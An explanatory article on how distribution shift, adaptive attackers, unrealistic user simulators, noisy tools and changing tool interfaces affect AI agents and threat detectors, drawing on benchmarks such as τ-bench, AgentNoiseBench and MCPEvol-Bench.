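# How AI agents trained on controlled datasets cope with changing threats and unpredictable users

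## Why a fixed training set goes out of date

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, such as calling a software tool, issuing a refund or shutting down a computer, rather than only answering questions. Many agents depend on detectors, which are models that classify inputs as threats or harmless material. Developers usually train and test both agents and detectors on curated datasets, which are fixed collections of examples that people have selected, cleaned and labelled. In use, customers phrase things in their own way, software interfaces change, and attackers try something new once the old method stops working. Machine-learning researchers call any difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use a distribution shift.

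Security researchers ran into this problem early. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) describes a popular strategy in network intrusion detection research, which was to learn a profile of normal traffic and treat departures from it as possible attacks. Such a profile describes one network over one period. If staff later install a new video-conferencing program, the profile no longer matches normal traffic, and the system may treat the program's harmless traffic as a possible attack.

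### Four ways the data can change

Write x for an input and y for its correct label. For a filter that screens a company's email, x is a message with its sender, subject and text, and y is either "phishing" or "harmless". The training data are a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every pair of message and label. Most definitions of shift start from the two ways of splitting that distribution, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students have learned, sets out as follows:

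P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is the share of each label. P(y | x) is the chance that a given message is phishing, and P(x | y) describes what phishing or harmless messages look like.

Suppose the company opens an office in Lisbon and begins to receive mail in Portuguese. The distribution of messages, P(x), has changed, but the probability that a given message is fraudulent, P(y | x), has not, since a fraudulent message is still fraudulent in Portuguese. This is called covariate shift, and the filter performs worse under it because its training data contained few messages like the new ones.

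Suppose a tax-season campaign raises the share of phishing from 1 message in 1,000 to 1 in 50, with the same sort of messages as before. This is label shift, because P(y) has changed but P(x | y) has not.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). For example, messages asking staff to confirm their details on a certain payroll site were routine until the company changed its payroll provider, but identical messages are now fraud. The strict definition, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) also gives, requires P(x) to stay the same. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android malware detectors, uses the term more loosely for any departure of incoming data from the training data that makes a model obsolete, and much of the security literature follows that usage.

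The last case is a schema change, in which the structure of x changes. The mail provider replaces the single "sender" field with separate fields for the display name and the verified address. None of the four factors has changed in the ordinary sense, because x is now a different kind of object. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for data in tables, calls this feature shift and gives the example of sensors that monitor forest disease. If a sensor fails and nobody replaces it, its column disappears from the table, whereas replacing it with a less precise sensor keeps the column but shifts its values.

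These cases are harder to tell apart in a running system than their definitions suggest. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained on patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. One January it flags 5% of patients. The model has not changed, so the inputs must have, but two possible explanations call for conflicting corrections. Under covariate shift, a patient with a given cough is as likely to have pneumonia as before. In an epidemic, which is an example of label shift, that likelihood rises sharply while the symptoms of the disease stay the same, so a model that keeps the old likelihood underestimates how common the disease is. Lipton and colleagues point out that nobody can correct the model from unlabelled data without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

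### When threats are rare

Label shift deserves numbers, because it can ruin a detector whose skill has not changed at all. Take a detector that catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is right:

P(threat | alarm) = 0.99 P(threat) / [0.99 P(threat) + 0.01 P(harmless)]

The table applies it to a million inputs. The last column is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of threats caught, which is always 99% here).

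| Share of threats | Threats caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 0.66 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.02 |

The top row applies to a developer testing on a balanced dataset, while an operator on a quiet network faces the conditions in one of the bottom two. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion must hold its false-alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before the share fell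 that low.

An operator can also estimate the share of threats from the alarm rate. If that share is π, this detector raises an alarm on a fraction 0.01 + 0.98π of all inputs, so an alarm rate of 5.9% implies that 5% of inputs are threats. Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of classes and prove that the estimate converges on the true shares as the samples grow. The method depends on threats looking the way they did when the detector was tested. Suppose the true share is 5% but attackers have changed their methods, so that the detector now catches only half of them. Alarms fall to 3.45% of inputs and the formula returns 2.5%. The operator would conclude that attacks had become less common, when in fact more of them were getting through.

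### What more data can and cannot repair

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put a ceiling on what a shift can cost in a two-class problem. They call the setting that supplied the training data the source domain and the setting of use the target domain; one of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users and then adapted to a new one. For any model h from a class of models H, with high probability,

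target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

plus an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples used to estimate d grow.

The source error is how often h is wrong on data like its training data, which is what an ordinary test measures.

The divergence d compares the source inputs with the target inputs. Any two models in H disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models in H, is ½ d, so ½ d lies between 0 and 1. Estimating d requires no labels. A practical approximation is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the further apart the domains are.

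The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error that any model in H achieves. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both domains, and training on the source alone cannot produce a good model for the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be that best joint model. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source inputs by at most ½ d. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

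In an invented example, the source error is 2%, ½ d is 15% and λ is 4%, so the ceiling on target error is their sum, 21%. If the developers collect ten times as much data of the same kind and halve the source error, the ceiling falls only to 20%. A larger source sample doesn't change the other two terms, which depend on the two domains and the class of models. A model may do much better than the ceiling, but more source data alone cannot guarantee a target error below 19%.

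More data of the same kind can even hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Pendlebury and colleagues describe a shortcut that arises when researchers take their harmless apps from a later period than their malicious ones. The harmless apps call Android functions that did not exist when the malicious apps were written, so a classifier can score well by telling new apps from old. Adding another hundred thousand apps collected in the same way would reinforce the shortcut, which fails when malware authors start to use the new functions, as they will. Prompt filters, which screen what goes into or comes out of a language model, have shortcuts of their own.

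Concept drift enters the bound through λ. Suppose the mix of messages stays exactly the same, but the correct label changes for 10% of them, as it did for the payroll messages. The divergence is then zero. Any single model is wrong about each of those messages in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 10%. A team that monitors only the incoming messages would notice nothing, because only the labels have changed.

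Later theorists have tightened the bound and extended it beyond two classes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that the change in label is still undefined where the target has inputs and the source has none, because the source has no correct label there. The paper instead pairs source inputs with nearby target inputs, using the pairing that turns one distribution into the other with the least total movement, and compares the labels within each pair.

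Neither result directly covers a schema change, because both assume that the two domains share one input space. A model that takes twenty named fields has no output for a record with nineteen, so its target error is undefined. There are also no common inputs on which to compare rates of disagreement, and no single model has errors in both domains from which to calculate λ. Chen and Xia's pairing needs a common space too, because it uses a distance between source and target inputs. Having the same number of columns is not enough, since *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (2024) requires each feature in a shared space to mean the same thing in both domains.

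Someone therefore has to convert the new data to the fields the model expects before it can run. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual practice of cutting off added fields and filling in missing ones. In their tests, they filled each missing field with its training average, or with its most frequent value if the field held categories. LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, lost on average about 6.5% of its accuracy on two-class tasks when a fifth of the fields were missing, and about 19% when two-fifths were. Losses grew roughly in line with the importance of the missing fields. *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression* (2026) warns that filled-in values may add enough bias that the source data harms performance on the target.

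*A Recent Survey of Heterogeneous Transfer Learning* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 60 methods for source and target data that differ in their features or labels. Many of these methods map both domains into a common space. The bound can apply inside that space, but it does not guarantee that the mapping preserved the information that mattered.

For an agent built on a language model, renaming a field in a tool description does not formally change the input space, because the description is still text. The agent does not crash and still produces some action, so testing is needed to find out whether it handles the new names correctly.

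### When the change is a response to the defence

When a company opens an office in Lisbon, the mail its filter has to sort changes. This kind of drift is ordinary and unintentional, and a developer can hope to sample it, measure it and catch up. An attacker, however, deliberately looks for inputs that the model gets wrong.

Malware changes in ways that can weaken detectors both by accident and by design. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) draw on earlier work to distinguish three causes of change. Malware authors fix bugs and add functions. The compilers and software libraries they use also change. And some authors compress, encrypt or otherwise disguise their programs so that detectors miss them. Detectors lose accuracy over the years after training, and the first two causes may contribute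 to this unintentionally.

A low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker who can try again. If a filter misses 1% of attacks in a test, an attacker who submits 300 variants, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. They can then send that one repeatedly, and the miss rate on the attacks the filter receives approaches 100%, even though the test result was correct for the attacks it covered. It therefore matters a great deal in security whether a test is static, with a fixed set of attacks, or uses an adaptive attacker, who observes the defence and revises the attack.

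The target domain in the bound now depends on the deployed model, h. Ben-David and colleagues fix both domains and then bound the error of every model in the class. If developers deploy a new model and attackers respond to it, the target domain changes, and a divergence estimated from last month's traffic does not cover the new one. Defenders are also slow to learn of the change because correct labels for malware often arrive after a long delay, as Kalný and colleagues note. If a detector keeps learning from live traffic, an attacker can gradually teach it that the attack is normal behaviour, which Axelsson listed among the known problems of anomaly detection.

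### Three kinds of response

In broader training, developers deliberately vary the data before release, using simulated customers, renamed tools or disguised attacks, so that it covers more of what the system will encounter in use. This covers only the variations that developers thought of or could generate, and attackers can look for others.

Updating a model after deployment brings the source domain closer to the target as the target changes. Garg (2025) distinguishes changing the information a model receives with each query from changing the model itself, in *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity*, which draws on practice at the security company Averlon. Retraining needs newly labelled examples, which people can supply only at a limited rate. It also risks forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns from new data.

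Limits enforced outside the model are rules in ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools. For instance, a rule might require a person to approve any refund above a set sum, whatever the model outputs. These limits don't change the model's error rate, but they restrict the damage an error can do. They also delay some correct actions.

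## Customer-service agents that meet real people

Customers leave out details, change their minds and lose patience, even though they are not trying to defeat a customer-service agent as an attacker would. Testing an agent on real people is slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. If real customers behave differently from the simulator, the agent faces a distribution shift as soon as it is deployed.

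### How τ-bench scores an agent

A widely used test of this kind is τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing database records. The simulator receives a description of what the customer wants, and the agent cannot see this description. The two then exchange messages.

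*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical shop task. A customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent has to identify the customer, find the order, check which products are available and make the right exchange through a tool call.

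Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for, such as the size of a refund. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, so an agent that sends the refund to the wrong card scores 0 even if it was polite.

A shop that handles thousands of returns needs an agent that succeeds every time, and an average success rate does not show whether it does. Yao and colleagues therefore defined pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.8 and its attempts are independent, then

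pass^8 = 0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

An agent with an 80% success rate would therefore succeed eight times in a row only about one time in six. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent over eight attempts, it is 1 − 0.2^8, or more than 99.999%.

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Its average is 80%, but its pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^8, or about 0.51. The figure of 0.17 applies when every task is equally hard, and it is the lowest value an 80% average allows. In practice, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Three successes in four runs give a pass^2 of 3/6, or 0.5.

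Repeated attempts partly test how an agent copes with rewording, because the simulator can phrase its messages differently each time. But the same simulator plays the customer in all eight conversations, so if it tends to give the order number without being asked, each attempt is likely to be easier for the agent.

### How simulated customers differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people and kept the rest of the benchmark unchanged. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants read a customer's instructions and then chatted with the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same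 customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Its success rate fell below 63.6% with four models that developers had fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

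GPT-4o is a representative case. The table compares its messages, when it played the customer, with those that people wrote.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| suggest trying something else | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details when asked, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it did not have the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and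 said it was unsure which booking was right, but still told the agent to add three bags to one that might have been wrong.

These habits make the agent's work easier. The agent doesn't have to notice that a detail is missing if the customer supplies the details early, or find another approach after a mistake if the customer proposes one.

Zhou and colleagues convert these comparisons into scores. If a behaviour appears at rate M in the simulator and rate H among people, the score is

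100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores about 48 on this formula for how closely its politeness matches that of real people, and about 7 for its use of short messages. The User-Sim Index averages six such measures of likeness: style, how the customer gives information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate, and the customer's ratings of the agent. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7 on the index, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

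Using a more capable model does not reliably help. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Better instructions may not help either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on those tasks. But the share of messages showing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt may exist, but the result shows that making one behaviour more realistic can make another less so.

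People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Neither verdict is fully reliable, because a customer cannot see the database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong item, while the check accepts only one final state. An earlier audit also found faults in some of the tasks and their scoring. These faults make the exact success rates uncertain, although people and simulators worked on the same tasks under the same check.

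The study may also understate the gap. Participants were playing a role and had no money at stake, so they had less reason to get angry. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-play. In a trial on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject conversations with confused or careless customers, the agent's success rate with the general public would be lower than 63.6%.

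### Errors in both directions

Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with people, using the shop tasks and an older agent, GPT-4o. They first varied the simulator and kept the agent the same. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviations over three runs were between 1.2 and 3.5 points, so chance may explain some of the nine-point spread. Even so, a developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

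They then chose 18 tasks to test with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The average success rate in simulation was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks fairly close.

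The average success rates with simulated and real users are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Simulation therefore understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones. Seshadri and colleagues measure this with a calibration error, the average gap between simulated and real success rates across difficulty levels, ignoring direction. The calibration error was 15.1 points, while the overall averages differed by about 5.

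The way tasks were selected may explain part of the result for the hardest ones. An agent that would succeed at a task 20% of the time in the long run still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8^5). The task would then join the 0% group, and its success rate would probably rise in any later test, whoever played the customer. This selection effect doesn't easily explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%. The average for all the shop tasks was 67.8% with the same simulator, so a rerun would more likely have moved the 60% group up than down. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task can greatly change a group's average.

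A simulator can also make a task look harder by imitating customers badly. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. They blamed the agent in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and the customer in 40.0%, compared with 24.5% and 62.2% in the conversations with people. They explain the higher share of customer faults among people by saying that people are ambiguous, misunderstand things and follow instructions only in part. This should not reassure companies much, since dealing with confused customers is a large part of customer service.

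The results also depended on who the customer was. Within the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
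| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for AAVE speakers. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. Because race and dialect went together in the sample, the study can't show whether the agent struggled with the dialect itself or with something else that differed between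 the groups. The figure for older AAVE speakers comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried changing the simulator's prompt, but no single prompt reduced the calibration error for every group. Telling the simulator to use polite expressions sparingly reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these changes are probably noise, because each prompt involved running the 18 tasks again and regrouping them by difficulty. A task with a true success rate of 50% gives the same number of successes in two sets of five runs only about a quarter of the time.

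### Training against a simulator

Many developers use simulated customers for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions in its more successful attempts more likely. If a simulated customer always gives the order number in its first message, an agent that asks for missing details gets no more reward than one that acts immediately, so training doesn't teach it to ask. When a real customer starts with just a name and a postcode, the agent may guess instead of asking. If the simulator responds politely to every mistake, the agent gets no practice with a customer who only repeats that the order is wrong.

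Neither comparison trained an agent and then measured this effect, so it remains an inference, though Zhou and colleagues warn of the same risk. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the simulator corresponds to the source domain and real customers to the target, so more simulated conversations alone would not close the gap.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the ranking of the agents changed, developers would know not to trust the simulated ranking. They would also need one set of human conversations for improving the simulator and another for testing it, because a simulator that had learned from the test conversations would seem more lifelike than it was.

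### Unclear requests and faulty tools

Another approach is to add specific faults to the conversations. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied records of real conversations between users and agents and defined five kinds of user noise and five of tool noise. Their examples start from a customer who asks how many suitcases a reservation allows, where the correct tool response shows an economy ticket with one bag.

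| Noise | Example |
|---|---|
| User: ambiguous | The customer does not mention the reservation |
| User: inconsistent | The customer believes the allowance is either one or three bags |
| User: redundant | The customer asks the same question twice |
| User: topic drift | The customer adds questions about meals and seats |
| User: boundary probing | The customer asks whether one bag too many would be acceptable |
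| Tool: execution failure | The reservation system returns an error |
| Tool: incomplete | The response leaves out the cabin class |
| Tool: erroneous | The response shows first class and three bags |
| Tool: misleading | A note claims that passengers can often bring extra bags free |
| Tool: redundant | The response contains timestamps and debugging data |

None of this noise renames or replaces a tool. The user noise mostly changes what the customer asks for and leaves the simulator's style intact, so the customers in these examples still write long, polite sentences, unlike many of the people in Zhou and colleagues' study.

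To produce the noise, Wang and colleagues use a language model that rewrites user requests and tool responses. They improve its instructions, θ, by trial against a strong reference agent, for which they give OpenAI's o3 as an example. The aim is to find

θ* = the θ that most reduces the reference agent's performance, provided that the task remains solvable

They then freeze the instructions θ* and use them for every agent they test. Each task must remain solvable so that a failure can be attributed to the agent. This condition matters most for erroneous responses, because an agent that reads "three bags" cannot tell from that response alone that the number is wrong. The task is solvable only if a second call or some other record gives the correct figure. Freezing the instructions makes comparisons fair, but it also makes the test static.

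Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2. They tested some both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The table gives average success rates over four attempts on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also use tools. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise | Share lost to tool noise |
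|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (thinking) | 87% | 78% | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 81% | 72% | 61% | 25% |
| GLM-4.6 (thinking) | 75% | 68% | 56% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (thinking) | 73% | 65% | 57% | 22% |
| o3 (thinking) | 70% | 68% | 57% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 58% | 50% | 31% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% | 46% |

A model's rank without noise is a poor predictor of its rank with noise. Qwen3-Max led by six points without noise but fell behind GPT-5.2, Claude and o3 when the tools malfunctioned. The pattern was similar on VitaBench, a test with tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, where GPT-5.2 fell from 53% to 45% under either kind of noise. Across all the tests, Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 20.8%, apparently as a share of the original score.

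On τ²-Bench, tool noise hurt the performance of every model in the table more than user noise did, and failed calls were the most damaging tool fault. Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model can often work out what a badly phrased request means but has no other source for a fact that a tool fails to supply. They also suspect that user noise may have seemed so mild partly because the user simulator is hard to control. A small drop in performance under simulated user noise is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle real customers.

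The paper describes contradictory instructions as the most harmful kind of user noise and the effect of ambiguity as limited, but its detailed results vary by setting. In the shop tasks, ambiguous requests hurt every model listed more than contradictory ones did. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 74.1% to 56.2% with ambiguity and to 60.0% with contradiction. Missing details are probably more harmful than contradictions in these tasks because the agent has to pick one product from dozens of similar ones.

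Wang and colleagues also conclude that stronger reasoning does not make agents more robust. They saw thinking models treat noise as a meaningful clue and build elaborate explanations around it. Their figures are more mixed. With tool noise on τ²-Bench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept 78% of its noise-free score with thinking and 68% without, and GLM-4.6 showed a similar difference. On questions that required searching for facts, Qwen3-Max showed the reverse, keeping 67% with thinking and 77% without.

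### Training agents on noise

If clean training data leaves agents unprepared, developers can add noise to the training. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, did this with two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. Several of the researchers had also worked on AgentNoiseBench. Their method, NoisyAgent, builds on a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares many attempts at the same task. The training procedure gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly it encourages or discourages the actions in that attempt:

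advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

NoisyAgent makes up to half of the attempts in noisy conditions and calculates the advantage separately for clean and noisy attempts. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in six of eight clean attempts and two of eight noisy ones, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all sixteen attempts were grouped together, every success would have an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, a success has an advantage of about 1.73 in noisy conditions but only 0.58 in clean ones, while a failure has an advantage of −0.58 in noisy conditions and −1.73 in clean ones. The agent therefore learns more from its rare successes in noisy conditions, and the procedure doesn't penalise it heavily for the failures that are normal there.

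Training begins without noise. When the success rates with and without noise differ by less than 5 percentage points, the procedure makes the noise more frequent and more severe. The language model Qwen2.5-72B produces the noise and plays the customer.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained agents on AgentNoiseBench. The table shows average success rates for Qwen3-32B. "Clean training" means training without noise, using GSPO, the reinforcement-learning method that NoisyAgent builds on.

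| Tasks | Test conditions | Untrained | Clean training | Noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Noisy | 31.1% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Shop | Clean | 49.1% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Airline | Noisy | 31.5% | 39.0% | 46.0% |
| Airline | Clean | 38.0% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| Food delivery | Noisy | 19.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |
| Food delivery | Clean | 23.0% | 27.3% | 29.0% |

Across both models and all six types of task, noisy training raised scores in noisy tests by 1.25 to 7 points compared with clean training. Some of the smallest gains could be due to chance, but all twelve comparisons showed a gain. Noisy training also raised scores in clean tests, by 0.5 to 3 points.

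Noise still hurt Qwen3-32B after noisy training, lowering its score on the shop tasks by 17 points, compared with 21 points after clean training. Chen and colleagues also report pass@4, the chance of at least one success in four attempts, which was 65.8% on the noisy shop tasks. But a customer usually makes one attempt, and the average success rate per attempt was 43.2%. A company would also want to know pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed, which can't be higher than that average.

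The amount of noise also mattered. When Chen and colleagues added noise to every training attempt, the smaller model succeeded in only 13.3% of the noisy delivery tasks, compared with 11.8% with no training, 16.0% with clean training and 21.5% with the full method. Agents apparently need some clean attempts to learn what success looks like.

The trained agent was better at finishing tasks it had started. In one shop task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while the tools produced intermittent errors. The untrained Qwen3-8B identified both items correctly, then began to recommend desk lamps and never processed the return. The trained model succeeded on 23 shop tasks that the untrained one failed. In 78% of these, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but did not take the final action. Noisy training also reduced the average number of tool calls under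 noise from 13.9 to 11.4, although the agent's messages became about twice as long. Each training run took three to five days, on 32 specialised processors for the smaller model and 64 for the larger.

It is still unclear whether these gains would extend to kinds of noise the agents had not met in training. Chen and colleagues trained their agents on ambiguous, inconsistent and redundant requests, and on tool responses that were failed, incomplete, misleading or partly irrelevant. AgentNoiseBench tests agents on nearly the same categories, although a different model produced the training noise, so the agents did not simply memorise the wording of the test.

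Topic drift comes closest to an exception, because it appears in AgentNoiseBench and not in the list of training noise. But Chen and colleagues do not report results by noise type, so the overall gain could come entirely from the familiar types. The tasks may also have been familiar. The main text says the training tasks were artificially generated, while an appendix gives their source as τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks behind the tests. The agents trained without noise had the same advantage, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between the two methods, but both could look better here than they would with an unfamiliar business.

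A direct test would leave one kind of noise out of training and then measure the agent's performance on it. Failed tool calls would be a good choice because they hurt performance more than any other tool fault in AgentNoiseBench. If an agent trained on other kinds of noise handled failed calls better than an agent trained without noise, it would have learned something more general than how to respond to the specific faults in its training.

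## Tool-using agents whose interfaces change

In those tests, noise made tools return errors or wrong data, but the tools kept their names and fields. Once tools are in use, developers rename fields, add tools and rewrite the code behind them. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to software. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

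### How an agent calls a tool

A host program runs the agent and asks each server for a list of its tools. It gives the language model each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema that lists the arguments, their types and which ones are required. The model returns a tool name and arguments. The host sends these to a running copy of the server, where code called a handler carries out the action. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary call contains only the name and the arguments, so it doesn't record which description the model read or which version of the handler that description belonged to.

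Take an invented shop whose agent has a tool called `issue_refund`, with two required fields, `order_id` and `amount`. The shop owes a customer $25 on order 1042, so the agent forms the call

`issue_refund(order_id = 1042, amount = 25)`

The table follows this call through four changes.

| Change | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The shop renames `amount` to `refund_amount` | Sends `amount` | Error, because a required field is missing |
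| The schema has the new name, but an example in the description has the old one | Copies the example | The same error |
| The shop adds `issue_credit`, which "returns money for an order" as shop credit | Calls `issue_credit` with valid arguments | No error, but the customer gets credit instead of a card refund |
| `amount` keeps its name but is now in cents | Sends 25 | No error, but the customer gets 25 cents |

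An error gives the agent a chance to try again. The renamed field causes an error only because the field is required and the server checks for it. If `amount` were optional and defaulted to a full refund, a server that ignored unknown fields would refund the whole order without returning an error. An outdated example can also fail silently if it contains an old value that the schema still allows, such as a reason code whose meaning has changed. The change to cents is especially hard to notice if the shop doesn't update the description, because nothing the agent reads has changed.

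### What interface drift costs and what repair recovers

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested renamed fields, outdated examples and "distractors", which are added tools with overlapping descriptions. The paper uses "interface drift" only for changes that leave a tool's behaviour the same, so the term excludes the change to cents.

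The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. The tests included 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, in which the details of a request are scattered through a conversation between several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which consists of single requests. The BFCL tests were harsher, with three distractors per task instead of one.

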